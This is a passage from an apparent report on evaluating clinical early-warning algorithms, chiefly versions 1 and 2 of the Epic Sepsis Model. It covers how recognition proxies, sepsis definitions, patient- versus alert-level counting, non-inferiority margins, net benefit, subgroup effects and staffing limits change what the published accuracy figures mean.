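In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They had no record of when clinicians first suspected sepsis, so they used a recognition proxy, a recorded act that suggests suspicion. Their proxy was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or blood cultures. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

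| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts predictions made when patients already had sepsis. The second is close to what the 2021 Michigan study measured. Only the third covers patients for whom an alert could have given staff new information, and the model caught one in five of those cases.

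The result also depends on which clinical order ends the count. When Kamran and colleagues stopped counting at the first blood culture, the AUROC fell to 0.53, but when they stopped at the first order for fluids, it fell only to 0.61. Clinicians tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so a culture order reveals more about what they think.

However, much of the drop probably comes from the harder task of predicting earlier, with less data, rather than from the loss of information in clinicians' orders. In the sepsis cases, the record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first treatment order, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51,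 compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model.

A result below 0.5 may also be partly due to the method. The researchers took each patient's highest score in the period they counted. That period was probably short for patients with sepsis, whose clinicians acted early, and longer for many of the others, who had more time to reach a high score by chance. It is safer to conclude that version 1 had no useful ability to find sepsis at Michigan before clinicians did than that it ranked patients backwards.

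### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Version 2 uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

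The largest independent test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each site had retrained the model on local data and was using it live. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

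| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case of sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| High scores per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
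| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 is clearly the better model. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Version 2 also passes the test that version 1 failed. When the researchers stopped counting at the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among the patients it flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. The company's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, are in line with the independent ones, as expected when both use the same definition.

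The differences between sites are large enough to matter to a hospital considering buying version 2. Version 1 at its best site had a higher AUROC than version 2 at Michigan. A hospital that copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 when it needed Michigan's 14 would miss many more cases than it expected. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which version 1's performance also varied, and was worse in those with more sepsis.

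Some of the variation comes from which patients are counted. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, which suggests that many were emergency visits by people who went home the same day. A patient with a sprained ankle is easy to tell from one with sepsis, and every such pair raises the AUROC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals in the Boston area, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Emergency visits that ended without admission made up 68% of all encounters.

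The last row of the table usually gets too little attention. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would have lowered the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A nurse can work out a NEWS total within minutes of a patient's arrival, so leaving these patients out of a comparison with NEWS favours the algorithm.

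The alerts were also live, as some were at Yale, and could have made the model look more accurate by prompting the orders for cultures and antibiotics that count toward the researchers' definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more common after the switch to version 2 than before it. But all four sites had already been using version 1 for alerts, so the check can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

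### Whether an alert came before suspicion

A small drop after the first order is removed is good evidence for version 2, but an order is only an indirect sign of suspicion. The nurse in the example was worried half an hour before the doctor ordered anything. She may have taken the woman's blood pressure more often during that time, and an algorithm can learn from how often staff take measurements as well as from the results.

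Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish a model's reliance on clinicians' suspicions from ordinary data leakage, in which a model gets information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A lactate order from ten minutes ago is real information, and the model is allowed to use it, so checks for leakage won't catch the problem. But the order exists only because somebody was already suspicious, so a good result with it is little evidence that the model works for patients whom nobody has begun to worry about. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models with the full record.

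No proxy for the moment clinicians recognize sepsis is ideal. A note of "suspected sepsis" is closest to that moment, but busy clinicians write notes late or not at all. A test order has a clear timestamp, but some hospitals order lactate tests routinely. Antibiotics are a firmer sign but come later, and diagnostic codes may come days later. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose a proxy before they begin and then repeat the analysis with other proxies.

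Results from Mass General Brigham show why repeating the count is worthwhile. Using the international definition of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they counted only predictions made before the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital that checked only the cutoff for cultures would conclude that the model's accuracy didn't depend on clinicians' suspicions. Stopping the count early also changes which patients remain in it and how common sepsis is among them, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from clinicians, as Yang and colleagues warn.

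Yang's group propose three tests for developers who claim that their system recognises a change before clinicians do. The first estimates when the problem first became recognisable. Reviewers read a patient's record as it stood at a series of times and decide at each one whether it already showed that something was wrong, without seeing the algorithm's scores or what happened next. In one example, the patient is on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and the reviewers see only what was available by six in the morning. The second test measures how well the algorithm's scores agree with the reviewers' judgements and how many false alerts it gives per unit of patient time. The third checks whether the alert came after the problem was recognisable but before the proxy, and the researchers repeat it with other proxies.

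An alert that passes all three would be strong evidence that the system noticed something staff had not yet acted on. But the proposal is an argument about method and has not yet been tried on patients. Expert review is expensive, although the proposal would limit it to a sample. Reviewers also see only the written record, so they miss any worry a nurse didn't write down. Most hospitals will have to settle for the simpler check of running the system silently and counting only what it predicts before the first order.

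### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also tested how much the definition of sepsis matters. They ran version 2 silently for almost six months on 198,494 encounters and judged the same scores against three definitions. Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, requires a suspected infection (in practice, a culture and antibiotics) and a clear worsening of organ function. The version based on SEP-1, the US quality measure, requires two or more SIRS criteria with organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which public health agencies use to track sepsis, requires a longer course of antibiotics. The last two columns use a threshold that balanced false alerts against missed cases.

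| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, and its PPV is highest under Sepsis-3. The PPV is lower under SEP-1 because fewer than half as many cases met that definition. A supplier could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 even though 94% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

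These definitions serve different purposes, and none is the correct one. Comparing an algorithm with usual care is a more awkward problem, because Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, and the Adult Sepsis Event include only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their count contains no untreated sepsis. Under such a definition, clinicians can recognize a case late but can never miss one, because a case they missed doesn't count as sepsis. If an algorithm flagged a patient whose sepsis clinicians had missed, researchers would record a false alarm.

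A hospital can partly solve this problem by having doctors review the charts of a random sample of patients, including some who received no antibiotics. Without that review, it can compare only how early the alert system and the clinicians identified the treated cases.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Suppose a system watches 1,000 patients, of whom 40 develop sepsis. It flags 100 patients at least once, including 30 of the 40 before their sepsis begins. Per patient, its sensitivity is 75%, its specificity is 93% and its PPV is 30%, which most hospitals would consider good.

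But the system rescores patients all day and sends a new alert whenever the score is high. The 30 patients who developed sepsis set off an average of ten alerts each before it began, two of them in the last eight hours. The other 70 patients set off an average of eight each. Staff therefore got 860 alerts, of which only 60 came in the eight hours before sepsis began.

| What is counted | Correct | Total | PPV |
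|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged at any time before sepsis | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Every alert, if sepsis follows within 8 hours | 60 | 860 | 7% |
| Each patient's first alert, if sepsis follows within 8 hours | 12 | 100 | 12% |

The last row shows what happens if the hospital silences the system after a patient's first alert. Staff get 100 alerts instead of 860, and the PPV goes up. But in this example, only 12 of the 30 patients had their first alert in the final eight hours. The other 18 had their only alert much earlier, perhaps when a nurse looked at them and found nothing wrong. The share of sepsis cases with an alert in the last eight hours therefore falls from 75% to 30%.

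Real systems show the same pattern. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to version 2, using 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston. When they counted by patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they counted by prediction, with an eight-hour window for sepsis to begin, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they silenced alerts for eight hours after each one. They think early false alerts had silenced the system during hours when its alerts would have been correct.

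Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient is biased. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignored any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the system had little time to raise a false alarm. Ward staff can't select scores this way because they don't yet know who will develop sepsis.

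The drop at Tufts is unusually large, though. For individual predictions, Dutta's group found an AUROC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour window, and Wong's group found 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour one. Tufts used the standard version of the model without local retraining, which may explain some of the difference. The Tufts researchers also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis there began within 12 hours of admission, when scores were also highest, but that overlap doesn't raise an hour-by-hour average. "Prediction-level" results from two studies therefore may not be comparable.

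The time window can change the result just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated version 1 in two Houston emergency departments, where the model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of the encounters with an alert, giving a PPV of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. Counting sepsis at any time in the stay raised the PPV to 31.4% and the sensitivity to 41.5%, but in half of the cases counted as correct under this longer window, the alert came after the sepsis began. A long window is reasonable if the alert puts a patient on a watch list. If the alert calls someone urgently to the bedside, a window of a few hours is less misleading.

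### Alert burden

PPV doesn't show how much work a system creates. Two systems can each have a PPV of 10% while one sends a ward ten alerts a day and the other sends a hundred. The second finds ten times as many cases, but may send more alerts than staff can handle. A hospital needs to know how often a system sends alerts, for example per 100 patient-days, as well as how many alerts it sends for each true case.

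The number of assessments per true case can vary greatly with the counting method. For version 1 at Michigan, staff would have had to assess eight patients per case of sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports that the figure rose to 109 if they reassessed patients at every alert to find sepsis in the next four hours. The comparable figures for version 2 are 24 to 69, which is an improvement but still means many false alarms.

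However, those larger numbers overstate what a nurse would experience. Version 2 makes a prediction every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high for six hours adds 24 high scores to the count, but few hospitals would send 24 alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues still recommend silencing, along with a quick bedside check to sort true alerts from false ones. The Tufts result suggests that a hospital should first test how its silencing rule affects sensitivity.

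### Rules for a fair comparison

Before a hospital compares an algorithm with NEWS or with its own clinicians, it should write down the following rules and apply them to both sides.

1. Choose one definition of sepsis or deterioration and one way of timing its onset. Repeat the analysis with a second definition, and have doctors review a sample of charts to find cases that nobody treated.
2. Count the same patients for both systems. If one system has no score yet when a patient becomes ill, that is a miss. Report admitted patients separately from those who went home from the emergency department.
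3. Report results by patient and by alert. An alert means a message that staff would actually receive, after any silencing. Individual scores are a poor unit for this purpose, because the Epic model produces 96 a day and a nurse may calculate NEWS only twice.
4. Fix the time window to suit the response that the alert calls for, and don't count an alert after onset as a success.
5. Stop counting at the first order that suggests clinicians suspected the condition, then repeat with a different order. This applies to NEWS as well, since a worried nurse takes more observations and so gives NEWS more chances to trigger.
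6. Set the thresholds before looking at the results, and match the two systems on either sensitivity or alert burden, as Edelson's group matched sensitivity in the six-score comparison at Yale.
7. When the comparison is with clinicians, treat their first order as their alert. Their orders for patients who turn out not to have the condition then count as false alarms, just as the algorithm's do.

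## What it means to match the standard of care

Once a hospital has counted both systems' errors by the same rules, it has to decide whether the new system's counts are good enough. The decision is easy if the new system misses fewer patients and raises fewer false alerts, but many new systems do better on one and worse on the other.

In the earlier group of 10,000 admitted patients, 400 deteriorated. The existing score flagged 2,000 patients, including 200 of those 400. Suppose a new algorithm catches 220 of the 400 but flags 2,600 patients.

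| | Existing score | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Deteriorations caught | 200 | 220 |
| Deteriorations missed | 200 | 180 |
| False alerts | 1,800 | 2,380 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 55% |
| Specificity | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| PPV | 10% | 8.5% |

Whether the new system "at least matches" the old one depends on what the phrase means. It could mean that the new system misses no more cases and raises no more false alerts, or that it is worse by no more than an agreed margin. It could also mean that the new system does at least as much good overall, once someone weighs the extra cases it catches against the extra false alerts.

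### No worse on either kind of error

The strict reading is the simplest to write into a policy, and the new system fails it because of its 580 extra false alerts. Even a large gain in sensitivity would not make up for them. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run, in which the system scores live patients but shows staff nothing, in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Over three months, the P-WIN algorithm caught 73% of 99 critical events between 1 and 24 hours ahead. The unit's existing rule-based tool caught 39%, and the huddles in which staff name high-risk patients every 12 hours caught 23%. But P-WIN produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, compared with 0.12 for the existing tool, so it would fail the strict reading.

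Comparing the two systems at the same number of alerts avoids this problem. When its threshold was set to give as many alerts as the existing tool, P-WIN still caught 61% of events.

Even a system that matches the old one can fail a test by chance. Suppose a new system is exactly as good as the old one in the long run but flags somewhat different patients. In any one test, it has a roughly even chance of catching fewer deteriorations and a roughly even chance of raising more false alerts, so it would fail on at least one count about three times in four.

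### No worse by more than a margin

Researchers deal with chance by running a non-inferiority test. Once they have fixed the margin, they calculate the difference in sensitivity and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new system passes if

lower confidence limit of (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) > −margin

With a margin of 5 percentage points, the hospital would accept at most 20 extra missed patients out of 400. Suppose both systems catch the same 150 patients, the new one alone catches another 70, and the old one alone catches another 50. The new system is then 5 points more sensitive, with an interval from −0.3 to +10.3 points. It passes because the whole interval is above −5. Its specificity is 6 points lower, so it fails a 5-point margin on false alerts. It would pass a 10-point margin, but the hospital would then have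 to accept up to 960 more false alerts per 10,000 patients.

Suppose a small hospital runs the same test on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 deteriorate. Both systems catch 15, the new one alone catches 7, and the old one alone catches 5. The new system is again 5 points more sensitive, but the interval runs from −12 to +22. The new system fails the test even though it caught more patients, because the data can't rule out a loss of more than 5 points in sensitivity. This result is inconclusive and isn't evidence that the new system is worse.

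The precision of this test depends on how many patients deteriorate, and few of those admitted do. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy*, a breast-imaging study, needed 112 patients with cancer for an 80% chance of a conclusive result, assuming a sensitivity of 90% and a 10-point margin. By the same calculation, a score with a sensitivity of 50% would need about 310 deteriorations, because chance variation is greatest at that level. A 5-point margin would raise this to about 1,240 deteriorations, or 31,000 admissions if 4% of patients deteriorate. A single ward can't run a test of this size in a reasonable time, though fewer patients are enough if the two systems mostly catch the same ones.

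A hospital that wants to protect patients from both missed cases and false alarms has to test sensitivity and specificity together, and this joint test is harder to pass than either test alone. According to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, the power of the joint test is the product of the two separate powers, so a study with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 64% chance of passing both.

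Small samples also make the usual formulas unreliable. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, calculated how often a joint test would wrongly pass a new diagnostic test that was worse by exactly the margin. With 20 sick and 20 healthy patients and 5-point margins, the standard approximation wrongly passed it 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In a real comparison with 11 sick patients, two of the four methods they applied passed the new test and two did not. A weakness of their own approach is that it tests sensitivity and specificity each at a level of about 22%, on the reasoning that 22% of 22% is 5%. A system that missed too many patients but had excellent specificity could therefore pass about one time in five.

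A non-inferiority margin can also allow performance to decline with each replacement. If a hospital replaces a score that has a sensitivity of 50% with one at 46%, and later replaces that with one at 42%, each new score may pass a 5-point margin against the last, but the third misses 32 more of every 400 deteriorating patients than the first. *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* therefore reserves non-inferiority designs for comparators that already perform very well. It also calls for researchers to specify in advance what advantage, such as lower cost, would make up for a possible loss. By that standard, a score that misses half of all deteriorations is a poor comparator for a non-inferiority test, and a hospital should require a new system to outperform it.

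At the lower threshold at Yale, eCARTv5 caught 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations than NEWS did, a loss of 0.4 percentage points. With so many cases, the lower confidence limit for this difference can't be below about −1.3 points, however many deteriorations both scores caught, so eCARTv5 would pass with any margin of 2 points or more.

Someone still has to choose the non-inferiority margin. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, guidance on sepsis algorithms from a US coalition of health and technology organisations, includes a non-inferiority assessment against expert clinicians but gives no margin. Without a set margin, a hospital could choose one after seeing the results and pass almost any algorithm.

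### No worse in net benefit

Separate margins for the two errors leave out how bad one error is compared with the other. Net benefit includes this directly:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of deteriorating patients the system flags, FP is the number of false alerts, n is the number of patients, and p is the risk at which acting on an alert becomes worthwhile. If a doctor would examine a patient with a 5% risk of deteriorating but not one with a 4% risk, then p is 5%. She is willing to examine 20 patients to find one who is deteriorating, which means accepting 19 unnecessary examinations. Each false alert therefore counts one-nineteenth as much as a correctly flagged patient, which is 0.05/0.95. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* similarly explains that a 5% threshold implies leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse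 than an unnecessary treatment.

At p = 5%, the existing score's net benefit is 200/10,000 − (1,800/10,000) × 1/19, or 0.0105. Among 10,000 patients, this is equivalent to catching 105 with no false alerts. The table gives all results in this form and adds the option of assessing every patient without a score.

| Risk at which acting is worthwhile (p) | Existing score | New system | Assess everyone |
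|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 163 | 171 | 204 |
| 3.3% | 138 | 138 | 69 |
| 5% | 105 | 95 | −105 |

The new system is better than the other at a 2% threshold and worse at 5%. The two are equally good at about 3.3%, because the new system's 600 extra alerts bring 20 extra catches, or one in 30. At that threshold, staff think it is worth checking up to 30 patients to find one more.

At 2%, the new system beats the old one, but the last column shows that assessing everybody beats both. The new system leaves 7,400 patients unflagged, and 180 of them (2.4%) deteriorate. A hospital that would act on a risk of 2% should check those patients too. So the new system is the best of the three options only if p is between about 2.4% and 3.3%. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends comparing any model with both "treat all" and "treat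 none".

The value of p depends on what staff do after an alert. A low p is reasonable if a nurse only looks at the patient for two minutes, but p should be higher if the alert leads to broad-spectrum antibiotics and two litres of fluid, because a false alert then does more harm. The same algorithm could therefore match the standard of care on a ward where an alert prompts a bedside check and fall short on one where it starts a treatment protocol. Hospitals should agree on a range for p with the clinicians who will answer the alerts, before anyone has seen which value favours the product the hospital wants to buy.

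At Yale, the choice of p hardly matters, because NEWS produced about 41,500 more alerts than eCARTv5 to catch those 66 patients. NEWS would have the higher net benefit only if staff thought it worthwhile to check about 630 patients to find one.

Net benefit can also be used to compare algorithms with clinicians. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared triage nurses with five early-warning scores on 361,927 visits to a hospital in Rome. The outcome was death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses put 15,058 patients in the most urgent category, including 59.5% of those who had the outcome. A NEWS threshold of 7 flagged slightly fewer patients but caught only 36.3% of those who had the outcome. ViEWS, another score based on vital signs, caught as many as the nurses at a threshold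 of 6, but flagged about 23,900 patients. Across the range of p that the researchers considered relevant, the nurses' judgement had a net benefit comparable to or greater than that of every score.

The nurses could see the vital signs, so this compares a score with a nurse who already has most of its inputs. The triage category they assigned may also have influenced who went to intensive care. But the result makes it hard to defend replacing experienced triage nurses with any of these scores.

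Net benefit gives every false alert the same weight. That is unrealistic on a busy ward, where the fortieth false alert of a shift may do more harm than the first because staff have stopped paying attention. Net benefit also adds up gains and losses across patients regardless of who they are, which matters for the argument behind the requirement.

### The argument for parity

The case for requiring a new system to match current care seems to rest on three premises:

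1. A hospital owes its patients care no worse than they would get now.
2. A system's error rates measure how much harm its errors do.
3. The two systems' errors are interchangeable, so that one patient missed by the new system is no worse than one missed by the old.

If all three premises are true, a new system with higher error rates than the old one gives patients worse care than the hospital owes them. A new system must therefore at least match the old one. The argument is valid, but each premise needs some qualification.

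The first interpretation is the most plausible, but it sets a low standard where current care is poor. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study of the Epic Deterioration Index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest, cites an estimate linking 15% of avoidable hospital deaths to failures to recognise or act on deterioration. Matching that record is a reason to permit a new system, but it gives hospitals little reason to buy one.

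The first premise may be too strict in another respect. Suppose a quicker score misses one more patient in 10,000 but saves nurses several minutes at every round of observations. Patients could be better off overall if the nurses spent that time on care. The argument for accepting the extra missed patients fails if the hospital cuts staff instead.

The second premise is the weakest, because error rates count events and not their consequences. P-WIN's researchers counted four kinds of event: resuscitation after cardiac arrest, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of dilute adrenaline, and an unplanned breathing tube. Counted separately, these came to 139 events, of which 78 were adrenaline doses and only 10 were resuscitations. An algorithm that missed all ten cardiac arrests and caught everything else would have a sensitivity of 93%. The consequences also depend on what staff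 do. If the nurse has already called the doctor, a miss does little harm, and even a correct alert does little good when nobody comes. Error rates are still a useful screen, because an algorithm has to detect patients in trouble to help them, but only trials can show whether patients end up better off.

The third premise is false if it means that the same patients benefit. P-WIN caught many more events than the existing workflows but missed 2 resuscitations, 6 adrenaline doses and 4 unplanned breathing tubes that the rule-based tool or the huddle had caught. If the hospital had switched to P-WIN alone, those patients would have lost their warning.

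Such a trade can still be fair. A hospital can't promise detection to any patient, but it can give each one at least as good a chance of it as before. Nobody knows at admission which patients each system will catch, so if the losses fall at random, a higher average sensitivity means a better chance for everyone, and every patient would have reason to agree to the switch in advance. But if the losses fall mainly on people with dark skin or with cancer, those patients have a worse chance than before, and the higher average gives them no reason to agree.

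Equally sensitive systems also aren't interchangeable if they miss different kinds of patients. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that clinicians often recognise subtle signs before they show up in scores. A system that mostly misses patients who look obviously ill is therefore safer than an equally sensitive one that mostly misses patients who look fine, because nurses will notice many of the obviously ill patients without an alert.

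With these qualifications, the argument supports a narrower requirement than "match the error rates". A replacement should have at least as much net benefit as current care at an agreed p, and it should not meaningfully lower the chance of detection for any identifiable group of patients.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose that 300 of the 400 deteriorating patients belong to group A and 100 to group B.

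| | Deteriorate | Existing score catches | New system catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 150 (50%) | 185 (62%) |
| Group B | 100 | 50 (50%) | 35 (35%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 200 (50%) | 220 (55%) |

In the first table, the new system caught 20 more patients overall than the existing score. The overall figures don't show that it lost 15 points in group B.

Real algorithms perform unevenly across patient groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.87 for patients with infections and 0.77 for those with cancers. Deaths among cancer patients may be harder for any score to predict, so the gap doesn't prove that introducing the model would leave them worse off. To judge that, a hospital needs the old score's AUROC for the same patients.

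The P-WIN run has a similar problem. The algorithm caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. Tweedy and colleagues report that P-WIN "exhibited fairness" because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07), although they acknowledge that some groups had too few events for a firm conclusion. With that little data, the 26-point gap is better described as unresolved. A non-inferiority test would reverse the burden of proof by requiring data that rule out a serious loss.

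Parity, however, depends on how each group's care compares with what it received before, not on the gap between groups. The existing tool caught only 39% of events overall, so Black children may have gained from P-WIN too, though less than white children. CHAI's framework also includes equalized odds, a measure of whether a system's error rates are similar across groups. A system that is equally bad for everyone would satisfy this measure, and one that improves every group's care could still violate it. Hospitals have good reason to check both, but only the comparison with previous care shows whether the new system has made any group worse off.

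CHAI also suggests searching automatically for groups in which a system does badly, since people may not think in advance to check, for example, patients with cirrhosis. The problem is again too few events. If a group has 100 deteriorations and two equally sensitive systems disagree on 30 of them, the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity extends about 11 percentage points either way. A search through dozens of small groups will also find some in which the system appears to do worse only by chance, so the results need to be confirmed in a second set of patients.

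Few hospitals have enough patients to compare scores across many subgroups on their own. Churpek and colleagues could do so because they had data on nearly two million admissions. Suppliers are better placed than any one hospital to pool such data, but the study of the Epic Deterioration Index found that Epic did not report performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. A hospital can reasonably make those figures a condition of purchase. If it finds that the new algorithm does worse than the old score for some group, the simplest protection is often to keep the old score running as well.

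### Adding a system to existing care

If a hospital adds a second early-warning system but keeps using its existing score, the new system doesn't need to match that score. The relevant comparison is between care with and without the new system, so all that matters is how many extra patients it finds and how many extra alerts staff have to answer.

Suppose a second system has a sensitivity of only 40%, and 80 of the 160 patients it catches are ones the existing score misses. It would be a poor replacement for the existing score, which catches 50%, but together the two catch 280 of the 400, or 70%. If the second system flags 1,000 patients whom the existing score doesn't, the extra alerts have a PPV of 8%. They are worth answering at any p below 8%, assuming staff can keep up.

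Now suppose a more accurate system catches 190 patients, with a PPV of 19%, but all 190 are among the 200 whom the existing score already flags. If it also adds 300 false alerts, net benefit falls. The system could still help staff decide which flagged patients to see first, but it wouldn't help a hospital find patients the existing score misses. Similarly, an algorithm adds little to detection if it mainly flags patients whom clinicians are already treating, as version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model seems to have done at Michigan.

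The P-WIN figures are a good argument for using it to supplement existing workflows rather than replace them. P-WIN alone caught 8 of the 10 resuscitations in advance, and the existing workflows had caught the other two, so a unit that used them all would have had some warning of all ten. Ten is a small number, but keeping a huddle that staff already hold takes little extra effort.

The case is weaker when the extra alerts make staff less attentive. In the example with 280 catches, the benefit disappears if staff answer fewer than about 71% of the alerts, because 71% of 280 is about 200. This assumes that they answered every alert before and now skip some at random.

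### When staff can't answer every alert

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adjust net benefit for limited capacity and call the result "realized net benefit". In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to admit to intensive care, where only three beds are free. The model may correctly identify ten patients who need a bed, but seven of them gain nothing from the prediction.

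A limit like this can reverse the result for the replacement system. Suppose the response team can check only 2,000 of the 10,000 patients. With the existing score, it checks everyone flagged and finds 200 deteriorations. With the new system, it can check only 2,000 of the 2,600 flagged patients and finds about 169 deteriorations if it picks them at random. The new system then has the lower net benefit even at p = 2%. Checking the patients with the highest scores first would recover some of the loss.

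Researchers examined this problem in 2026 with records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospital system was considering a programme in which an algorithm sends alerts to a physician assistant, a clinician who works with doctors and who would monitor about 200 patients per shift for sepsis. The physician assistant can check only some of these patients, and other staff also request checks. The researchers assumed that a patient has a 10% chance of being checked without an alert and a 60% chance with one. On these assumptions, one in six of the flagged patients who are checked would have been checked anyway, so the alert adds nothing for them.

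According to the analysis, a hospital can flag too few patients, which leaves the physician assistant with spare time, or too many, which lets low-risk patients take up checks that sicker ones need. Its example has 100 people whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an algorithm that ranks them perfectly, and enough staff for 20 checks. The last column below follows from these numbers.

| People flagged | Checks requested | Checks done | Expected true cases among those checked |
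|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

In this example, flagging 30 people leaves five requests unanswered but finds slightly more cases than flagging 20, because flagged patients take the place of some lower-risk ones whom staff would otherwise have checked. Leaving capacity unused reduces the number of cases found by much more than this gain, as the first row shows.

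In simulations with the New York records, always flagging the top 20% or 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time than setting the threshold to suit the staff available. The researchers counted a case as found in time if treatment would begin within the eight-hour shift, since they assumed that every patient who needed treatment would eventually get it.

They also found that the model with the higher AUROC was not always the better choice. Version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.826 for sepsis in the next eight hours, compared with 0.806 for a model that the researchers trained themselves. But when the physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients per shift, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average. Epic's model did better at lower thresholds, which count equally in the AUROC but which the hospital would never use with so few checks available.

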